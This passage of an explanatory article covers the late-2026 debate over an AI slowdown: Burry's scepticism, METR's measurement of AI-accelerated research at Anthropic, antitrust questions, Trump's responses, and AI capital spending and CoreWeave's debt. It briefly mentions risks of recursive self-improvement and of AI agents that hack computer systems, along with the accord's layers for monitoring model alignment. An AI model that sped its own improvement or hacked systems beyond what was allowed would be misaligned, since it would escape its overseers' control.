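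Burry could have known about both results when he posted, and more followed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even if AI only imitates reasoning, it has produced correct proofs that nobody had found before.

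Success in mathematics doesn't settle whether language models will ever become AGI. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a model can check its own work, and a system that proves theorems may still be very bad at running a shop. But Burry's conclusion doesn't follow even if language models never become AGI. Amodei was worried about AI agents that break into computer systems and about AI that speeds up AI research, and neither requires a machine that can do everything a person can.

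The best evidence on the second worry is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. On these findings, Anthropic's progress was accelerating, so there was something to slow down.

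Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. They therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report, from August, had understated the acceleration. A company trying to impress investors would probably have exaggerated it. Anthropic did make a stronger statement on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading. In an amended filing, it said it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, but that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because that is a forecast, it is more open to Burry's suspicion than METR's measurement is.

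Burry took a different tone on 29 September, when he wrote on X that for the benefit of humanity the market should "tank hard" and stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public. Another user joked that this would keep Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, from selling shares. Burry agreed, though he may have been joking too. The reason he gave was that the companies would suck up and destroy trillions of dollars of capital, which he said might be the least of the damage.

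### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and a law makes it wait 60 days before using each new model for research. If the rival is exempt, one delay could cut the lead to about a month. If both have to wait, the lead stays roughly the same.

The law that Amodei outlined in November would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a company further back could catch up freely until it got close. Burry expects cheap open-source models to challenge the expensive ones. Many of the best open-source models come from China, where an American law wouldn't apply, so the leaders would be holding themselves back against those competitors. Amodei also supports export controls on chips, which do help American labs against Chinese ones, so Burry's suspicion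 is more plausible on that point.

Like the hyperscalers, the labs could also gain by slowing down together and saving the money they spend to keep up with one another. OpenAI, which spends $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, would benefit more than most. Customers would get new models later and might pay more for them.

On 18 September some of those customers, who were chatbot subscribers, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

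An agreement between the companies would be hard to prove under American law, because courts require more evidence than similar behaviour or similar public statements. None of the companies had publicly promised the others that it would delay a product.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that labs could talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Amodei's request would be odd if he wanted to run a secret cartel, since an exemption would bring officials into the arrangement. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

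### Two companies, two plans for selling shares

OpenAI and Anthropic had both been preparing to go public. According to 凤凰网, Altman said in September it would be unwise for OpenAI to do so in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. TechSpot reported that the company was looking to 2027 instead.

Burry's theory that hype sells shares doesn't fit well here, because OpenAI gave up the chance to sell any that autumn. His other theory, that the danger was an excuse to delay going public, is more plausible. OpenAI would have had to publish its accounts, which would have shown investors its losses and how much of the $70 billion belonged to partners. But its revenue was rising by half every quarter, and a company that cared only about its share price might have wanted to sell while that lasted. The delay looks expensive in hindsight, because by December investors had become more reluctant and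 OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion private funding round, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Landymore.

Anthropic went ahead with its public offering, filing publicly on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's first essay, and starting to trade on 19 November. The sale raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which Landymore describes as the largest ever and slightly below expectations. Investors therefore bought about 5.4% of the company.

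新浪网 argues that someone who truly feared human extinction would hardly rush to raise so much money to build more AI. Amodei answers that a careful lab has to stay in front to influence the rest, and that this takes money. His answer is coherent, but it also justifies whatever Anthropic would want to do for commercial reasons, and an investor can't tell from the share sale alone which motive is behind it.

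The prospectus doesn't help much to show whether the warnings were sincere, either. It acknowledges a possible existential risk to humanity, according to TechSpot, but American companies have to tell investors about serious risks and can be sued for leaving one out. Once the chief executive had written publicly about the danger, the lawyers could hardly have omitted it. Burry found the finances in the filing more alarming, and said they showed that the whole AI boom was "catastrophically vulnerable", according to Mark (2026), in *Wow, Morgan Stanley is actually telling the truth! We must be close*.

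### The labs had said it before

AI company leaders gave similar warnings years before they had shares to sell, which is the best reply to the charge of convenient timing. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave reliably well. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic also engaged directly with Burry's criticisms when its co-founder Jack Clark joined him and others in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* to debate whether AI was the real thing or a historic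 waste of capital.

This record makes it unlikely that Amodei invented his fears because of the share sale. It doesn't explain why he waited until September 2026 to ask for a slower pace, but METR's findings support the main reason he gave for changing his mind.

### Why a self-interested warning can still be true

If AI company leaders used the warnings to distract from slowing growth, that would be a good reason to check the evidence for existential risk before accepting their claims, but it wouldn't show that the claims were false.

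Someone might think there is a 20% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and then hear an AI executive warn of one. How much they should change that estimate depends on how likely the executive would be to give the warning if the danger were real, compared with if it weren't.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Your estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
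| Someone with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| An executive with some motive to exaggerate | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| An executive who would warn in any case | 90% | 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the warning is worthless as evidence, so the estimate stays at 20%. Even if Burry were completely right about the executives' motives, investors would have a reason to ignore the warnings but no reason to think AI is safer than they had thought before. To argue that AI is safer, he needs his claim about what language models can do, and the year's mathematics counts against that claim more than against his others.

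The two sides of this argument can't be told apart by their motives. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reported that on 15 September Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, and Nvidia's chief executive told the industry to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells more chips if the industry takes that advice, and Burry makes money if AI stocks fall. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic, comes closest to the table's first row.

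## How did Trump and other governments respond?

A lab that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading labs could have slowed down at any time, but competition had driven much of their progress. Investors valuing chip orders in September therefore had to guess whether governments would make the labs slow down together, or at least allow them to agree to do so.

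### Why a slowdown needed a government

Suppose several labs promise each other to delay their next models by six weeks. One of them could break the promise and make an extra $3 billion in sales by releasing early. If inspectors would catch it 60% of the time, cheating pays unless the fine is above $5 billion, because the expected fine has to exceed the gain:

0.6 × fine > $3 billion.

The outside evaluators Amodei wanted inside each lab would make cheating easier to detect, but they couldn't fine anyone. The labs couldn't write fines into a contract either, because courts don't enforce contracts that break competition law. A lab might still keep its promise out of conviction or to protect its reputation, but an investor forecasting Nvidia's 2028 chip sales can't rely on that.

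Share prices on 14 September give a rough idea of how seriously investors took the possibility of an enforced slowdown. The chip index lost about 4.9% more than the general fall in the market would explain. If a slowdown would make chip companies worth 30% less, and fear of one caused the whole 4.9% loss, investors had raised its probability by about 16 percentage points. If it would halve their value, the increase was about 10 points. Both figures are probably too high, since chipmakers had other troubles that day.

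### Trump's posts and the market

Donald Trump first commented in Ireland on Sunday 13 September, when reporters asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. "We could put guardrails," he said, but he complained that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins".

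Stock exchanges were closed at the time. Trump flew home that day, so his remarks came before trading began in Seoul and Tokyo, but they didn't prevent the heavy selling there.

On Monday Trump posted about AI six times. The Associated Press first reported on the posts at 10:14 a.m., in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. In the afternoon he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". CP24's version of the story, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), included that post by its 3:08 p.m. update, so investors had most of an hour to act on it before the market closed.

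Neither of Trump's statements visibly moved prices. Chip stocks should have recovered the most if he had convinced investors that no joint slowdown was coming, but they hardly recovered that day. The main indexes fell further on Tuesday.

One likely reason is that his opposition wasn't news. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Monday's posts as a sharp escalation of the administration's long-standing resistance to AI regulation. Anyone who read Amodei's essay on Saturday could have guessed that the White House wouldn't help. Trump had also said nothing that would stop the labs from slowing down voluntarily.

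Jensen Huang of Nvidia sided with Trump. Trump phoned him during a live interview at a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put the president on speakerphone to tell an audience of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reported the conversation at 4:52 p.m., after the New York market had closed.

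Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is reasonable, and the example of the broken promise suggests that leaders might call for regulation because a rule binding every lab hurts each of them much less than holding back alone. Basu explains Trump's motives mostly in political terms. AI gave him a race with China that America was winning, a huge construction programme and a booming stock market, and he had come to see the boom as his own.

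### Amodei's request for a waiver

Governments could permit a slowdown even if they wouldn't order one. Amodei wrote that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

Without one, safety is a weak defence for rivals who agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. If a delay were unlawful, subscribers who sued the labs and won could collect three times their losses.

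The day after Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Subscribers who sued the labs that week cited these statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. Working together on safety tests is much less risky under competition law than agreeing not to release models before a set date, but only an agreement on release dates would directly slow development.

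Earlier in 2026, before the warnings, some sympathetic senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued on 18 September.

The Trump administration was hostile to the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration also dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The exemption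 Law360 describes would cover a coordinated slowdown, making it much broader than Amodei's waiver for certain conversations.

Vice President JD Vance took a similar position on Tuesday 15 September. He rejected a slowdown in AI development, told Americans they "should not be scared", and called the companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He also found it telling that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*).

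Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest pace, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. The law that Amodei later outlined would avoid this problem by exempting companies far from the frontier. The administration's arguments also conflict. Trump thought strong regulation would bankrupt the leading labs, while his officials thought the labs wanted special treatment because it would entrench them.

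The labs may sincerely want both rules and an antitrust exemption, because a law might take years to pass and they could use the exemption in the meantime. But an exemption without a law would let the companies decide how much to restrict their own output, which competition authorities exist to prevent. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred official guidance, which might be enough for the labs to share test results but probably not for them to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

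### Congress and the voters

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that went much further than Amodei's proposal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A pause would threaten chip orders far more than Amodei's plan, which allowed training to continue.

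Investors had little reason to expect the bill to pass. It needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report, described Congress as apparently deadlocked on AI. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

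Public opinion was a better reason to think that US policy might change. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In each of two groups, Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters, 17% thought this almost certain. In another poll, 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters believed that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

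Hashim and colleagues conclude that Trump's stance would hurt him politically later. That's plausible, but people can be very worried about AI and still vote on the price of petrol. For chipmakers, the more immediate political danger was opposition to data centres, which use a lot of electricity and had become a major issue in November's midterm elections. When a town refuses planning permission for a data centre, chipmakers lose orders even if its residents aren't worried about extinction.

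### The United Nations, China and Europe

On 14 September, a French diplomatic source told AFP that the UN Security Council planned to meet on AI the following week. The same day, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for countries and companies to act urgently against "unprecedented risks". The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States can veto them, so the meeting couldn't produce a binding slowdown while Trump opposed limits. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

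China's government was also worried, partly about America. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned on 13 September that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and named models from Anthropic and OpenAI that are especially good at hacking. His warning is an argument for defending against American models, and perhaps catching up with them, rather than slowing down.

Amodei had described several possible agreements with rival states. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

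Xi Jinping visited the White House later in September, and the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in his second essay. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it requires less of either country than even the easiest agreement he listed.

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It doesn't set a maximum speed for AI development.

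### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an agreement with AI companies about the dangers of their models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, carries the signatures of Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of oversight:

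1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that they help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

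The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, although an auditor doesn't necessarily get an employee's access. None of the four layers requires a company to train its models more slowly. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves, so in the earlier example, the fine for breaking it would be zero. The policy posed little threat to chip orders, since he announced it alongside support for more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

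The accord says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so. On Sunday 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The long slide in chip stocks began three days later, but Reuters attributed it to debt and interest rates.

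In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). This was close to what he had said in Ireland before the posts, though it sounds very different from "hoax". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He was more willing to admit that AI carried risks, but his opposition to strong binding rules had hardly changed.

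### What bound the labs by December

No federal law limited how fast an American company could develop AI in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Federal security review before release, from August | Voluntary | No required delay |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No limit |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No limit; the largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
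| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before Congress | Would pause advanced development |
| Amodei's federal law | Outline | Would make labs wait before using new models to improve the next ones |
| Antitrust exemption | Not enacted | Could let labs agree on limits |

The government could still act against a single company. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models earlier in the year, and Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. But a ban on one lab's model might send its customers to another lab, which would need more chips to serve them.

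Casar said in November that a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, would be a priority in the next Congress. The ban would be closer to Amodei's proposed speed limit than to the pause in the September bill, and it would probably cost chipmakers less because companies could keep buying chips to run their existing models.

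## Why was AI spending expected to continue, and did it?

No law prevented the biggest buyers of AI chips from carrying on with the plans they had made before the warnings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records how much Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026. The companies' July forecasts were their last before shares fell on 14 September.

| Company | Plan for 2026 in January, $ billion | Plan in July, $ billion |
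|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 175 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–745 |

Amazon had spent $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), so its July plan was a 72% increase.

Spending plans for 2027 were vaguer. Alphabet told investors in October that it still expected a significant increase, as it presumably had before the warnings, but it gave no figure. Among outside forecasters, Morgan Stanley did give one. 第一财经's *摩根士丹利预计明年全球云端资本支出1.2万亿美元* (2026) reported on 24 September, ten days after the selloff, that the bank expected $1.2 trillion of cloud capital spending worldwide in 2027. The bank had thought that a deliberate slowdown would lower demand for training, but it evidently didn't expect the boom to end.

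### Contracts and construction

Much of the spending was hard to stop because the companies had already signed contracts, both with customers and with suppliers.

By the end of September, business customers had promised Microsoft $677 billion of future revenue, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. The equivalent figure for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was $578 billion, according to 鲍奕龙 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon earnings preview*, adds that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. Most of these contracts must predate the warnings, although the totals date from afterwards, because companies don't sign contracts on that scale in two weeks.

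Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. The purchases alone were more than four and a half times its capital spending for 2026, although some of the money was for energy and inventory. With so much already committed, Alphabet would have saved little by changing its plans.

Some contracts also give AI labs a reason to keep using the computers they rent. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, however much computing it uses. If Anthropic trains fewer models, it might as well use the computers for safety research or to serve customers.

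But some of the cloud companies' contracts are with frontier labs that can't pay what they have promised unless they grow a great deal. If a slowdown cut the labs' revenue, these contracts might delay the damage to chip orders by a year or two but not prevent it.

### Training a model and using it

A lab trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, often for months on one huge cluster of chips. The trained model then needs computing each time someone uses it, which is called inference. An insurer that uses Claude to read claims needs inference every day, and would still need it if Anthropic never trained another model. Slower AI development would first reduce demand for the computing used in training.

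How much this matters to chipmakers depends on how computing is split between training and inference. The best public estimate is old and covers only one company. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Training's share is probably lower at the big cloud companies, which also serve thousands of businesses that never train a frontier model.

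If training takes up a share s of all computing, and a slowdown cuts it by a fraction c, total demand stays level as long as inference grows by

s × c / (1 − s).

| Training's share of computing | Growth in inference that offsets a one-fifth cut in training |
|---|---|
| 71% (OpenAI in 2024) | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 9% |

Inference seems to have been growing faster than that. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models, could become as big as AWS's core computing business. The number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) that Bedrock processes grew nearly 17-fold in a year. Models also get cheaper to run, so the number of chips needed grows more slowly than the number of tokens. Meta expects the cost efficiency of its assistant Muse to improve more than tenfold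 in the next year. Even if Bedrock's models had become ten times as efficient, the service would still have needed nearly 70% more computing.

Microsoft's customers were also using more AI. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying for its Copilot assistant by usage grew by more than 75% in one quarter. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said "we still have demand that exceeds supply". While that lasts, most of the computers a lab frees up by cutting back on training will go to others who are waiting for them.

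### Luria and Ives

Gil Luria had predicted that hyperscalers would stop building if AI progress slowed, but he didn't expect it to slow soon. The labs hadn't announced a moratorium on training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down", he told Roytburg. He thought everybody would keep racing unless they all agreed to slow down.

He has mostly been right so far. By early December, the closest thing to a moratorium was Anthropic's decision to postpone one model by at least six weeks, and no other lab had to do the same. But "all or nothing" is too strong as a general rule. The 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would slow every frontier lab without stopping any, and might reduce chip orders only a little.

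Dan Ives expected spending to continue for a different reason. On the day of the selloff, he wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers could use the time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing down. Rivals would then buy the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't.

Ives's argument is persuasive if only a few labs slow down, but it fails if a rule binds every lab near the frontier, as Amodei proposed. Ives also assumes that trailing companies would speed up, or at least keep spending. A company three months behind a leader that has paused can catch up at its old pace without buying extra chips, and its shareholders might prefer that.

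### Z.AI's $5 billion

Roytburg illustrates China's determination with Z.AI, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, which raised about $5 billion that weekend. It sold roughly $2 billion of new shares in Hong Kong and $3 billion of convertible bonds, according to Wu (2026) in *China’s Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales*.

The bonds pay no interest and fall due in September 2027. Instead of being repaid, their owners can swap them for shares at HK$892.50 each, 25% above the HK$714 price of the new shares. Investors lent the money without interest, and paid slightly more than the bonds' face value, for the chance to profit if the share price rose above HK$892.50.

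Z.AI planned to spend about 60% of the proceeds on its next models and on what it called a "fully self-training system". If the system works as its name suggests, it would be a step towards the recursive self-improvement that Amodei had just warned about.

The timing of the sale makes it weaker evidence. Z.AI launched it on Friday 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, so investors hadn't weighed the warnings when the company set its terms. The company completed the share sale on 16 September and the bond sale on 18 September, according to 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026), but by then the buyers had signed agreements.

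Z.AI's shares fell by as much as 10.5% on Monday 14 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026). The warnings may have had little to do with this. Z.AI planned to sell new shares at 10% below Friday's closing price of HK$793, and the fall took the existing shares down to about HK$710, close to the price of the new ones.

The $5 billion was also small by American standards, since the four big American companies were planning to spend about $2 billion a day in 2026. US export controls limit what Nvidia can sell to Chinese labs, so Chinese spending can't easily replace lost American orders. Z.AI's fundraising is better evidence that China wasn't slowing down, as Ives claimed, than that Nvidia's shares were worth a high price.

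### What could have stopped the spending

The best reasons to expect a cut in AI spending were financial and had little to do with existential risk. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow had fallen from $209 billion in September 2025 to $151 billion in June 2026. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王馨霖, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings forecast negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for six large AI spenders, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029. Companies with negative free cash flow have to spend their savings, borrow or sell shares, and borrowing was becoming more expensive.

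Customers can also delay orders without cancelling them. If the four companies had moved 5% of their 2026 spending into 2027, suppliers' 2026 sales would have been about $37 billion lower, even though the companies would still have built the data centres. That would have mattered to investors who had paid high prices for fast growth.

### The October results

The companies reported third-quarter results in the second half of October. The spending and plans in this table come from Fitzgerald, and the cash flows come from 王馨霖, who cautions that the companies don't all calculate them the same way.

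| Company | Plan for 2026, $ billion | Change since July | Third-quarter capital spending | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | None | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | None | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 135–145 | Low end up by 5 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | Down by 5 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Total | 720–740 | Almost none | 210.2 | −26.1 |

The four companies spent a record amount in the third quarter, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. But about four-fifths of the quarter had passed before Amodei published his essay, so their plans for the rest of the year are a better test of whether the warnings mattered. The companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their targets, they would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December, about as much as in the third quarter.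 Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion, 41% more than it did in the third quarter.

The spending targets are still promises, and the companies won't report final figures until early 2027. A company could slow down without announcing it by spending less than its target.

Microsoft is the only one of the four that lowered its plan. The cut seems unrelated to Amodei's essay, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had responded favourably to it. Hood blamed late deliveries of capacity that Microsoft gets from other companies. Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter and spent $45.2 billion, so the shortfall accounts for nearly all of the $5 billion cut for the year. The missing capacity is due in the second half of its financial year, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), which would push the spending into early 2027. Microsoft also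 expected to spend more than $50 billion in the final quarter of 2026.

Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. Asked about the cost, Jassy said that spreading such an opportunity over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably together spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

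Shareholders were less enthusiastic. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, the worst day in the company's history, erasing $500 billion in market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's shares fell about 7% in late trading, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with positive cash flow for the quarter.

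Alphabet's shareholders had other worries besides capital spending. Search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and a European fine of $5.2 billion accounted for more than half of the company's negative cash flow. Still, investors were losing patience with companies that spent more than they earned. Their impatience could restrain AI spending in 2027 more than Amodei's essay did in 2026.

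### CoreWeave and the price of borrowing

Alphabet can use its savings to get through a bad quarter, but CoreWeave depends on lenders. When investors worried in October that higher interest rates would make AI data centres too expensive to finance, they sold CoreWeave's shares and bonds especially heavily.

The neocloud CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). In the third quarter it made $207 million from its operations, but its interest costs were about four times that, at $846 million. Its revenue had grown 168% in a year, but its net loss had grown more than sixfold, to $709 million.

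In mid-October the yield on CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 rose above 16%, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave's payments on these bonds didn't change, but new lenders would have wanted about 16% on similar terms, compared with the roughly 7% a year it paid on its existing debt.

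That difference can determine whether a data centre is worth building. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion to build one that will bring in $2.4 billion a year for six years, after running costs. At an interest rate of 7.25%, this income is worth $11.4 billion in today's money, and the project makes a profit. At 16%, it's worth only $8.8 billion, and the project loses money even though demand for AI hasn't changed.

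Traders were also charging about 10% a year to insure CoreWeave's debt against default. Reuters translated this into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The usual rough formula is

P = 1 − e^(−5s/L),

where P is the chance of default within five years, s is the yearly cost of insurance and L is the share of their money that lenders would lose. With s at 10% and L at 50%, P comes to 63%. If lenders expected to lose three-quarters of their money, the same price would imply a chance of only 49%. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so the traders' real estimate was probably lower than either figure. It was still very high for a company with more than $100 billion of signed orders.

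CoreWeave has to build data centres before it can collect most of the money from the orders, so the orders alone don't solve the problem. In November it expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on data centres in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. Its August forecast was slightly lower, at $35 billion to $39 billion, so even its lenders hadn't made it cut its plans for the year.

They did change how CoreWeave planned to pay. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that the parent company wouldn't issue more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". CoreWeave would instead take out a loan tied to particular customer contracts, and the rate discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%. Lenders accept less interest on such a loan because they rely on the customers' payments rather than on CoreWeave's general finances. On $5 billion, borrowing at 7.25% instead of 16% would save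 about $440 million a year, more than half of CoreWeave's operating income at its third-quarter pace.

CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. Most of its capital for 2027 would come from such payments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to Wheatley (2026) in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. CoreWeave would therefore rely less on the bond market and more on its customers and its main supplier. If customers stopped paying in advance, it would have to return to lenders who might still want 16%. Nvidia's support would also be another case of circular financing.

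### Did any company change its plans because of the warnings?

Neither the four big companies nor CoreWeave cited existential risk in explaining their spending plans. Microsoft blamed late deliveries and CoreWeave blamed bond yields, while Amazon and Alphabet did not change their 2026 plans. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of "superintelligence" in the companies' results, found none by Amazon or Alphabet. The count is a crude test, since an executive can discuss a slowdown without using the word.

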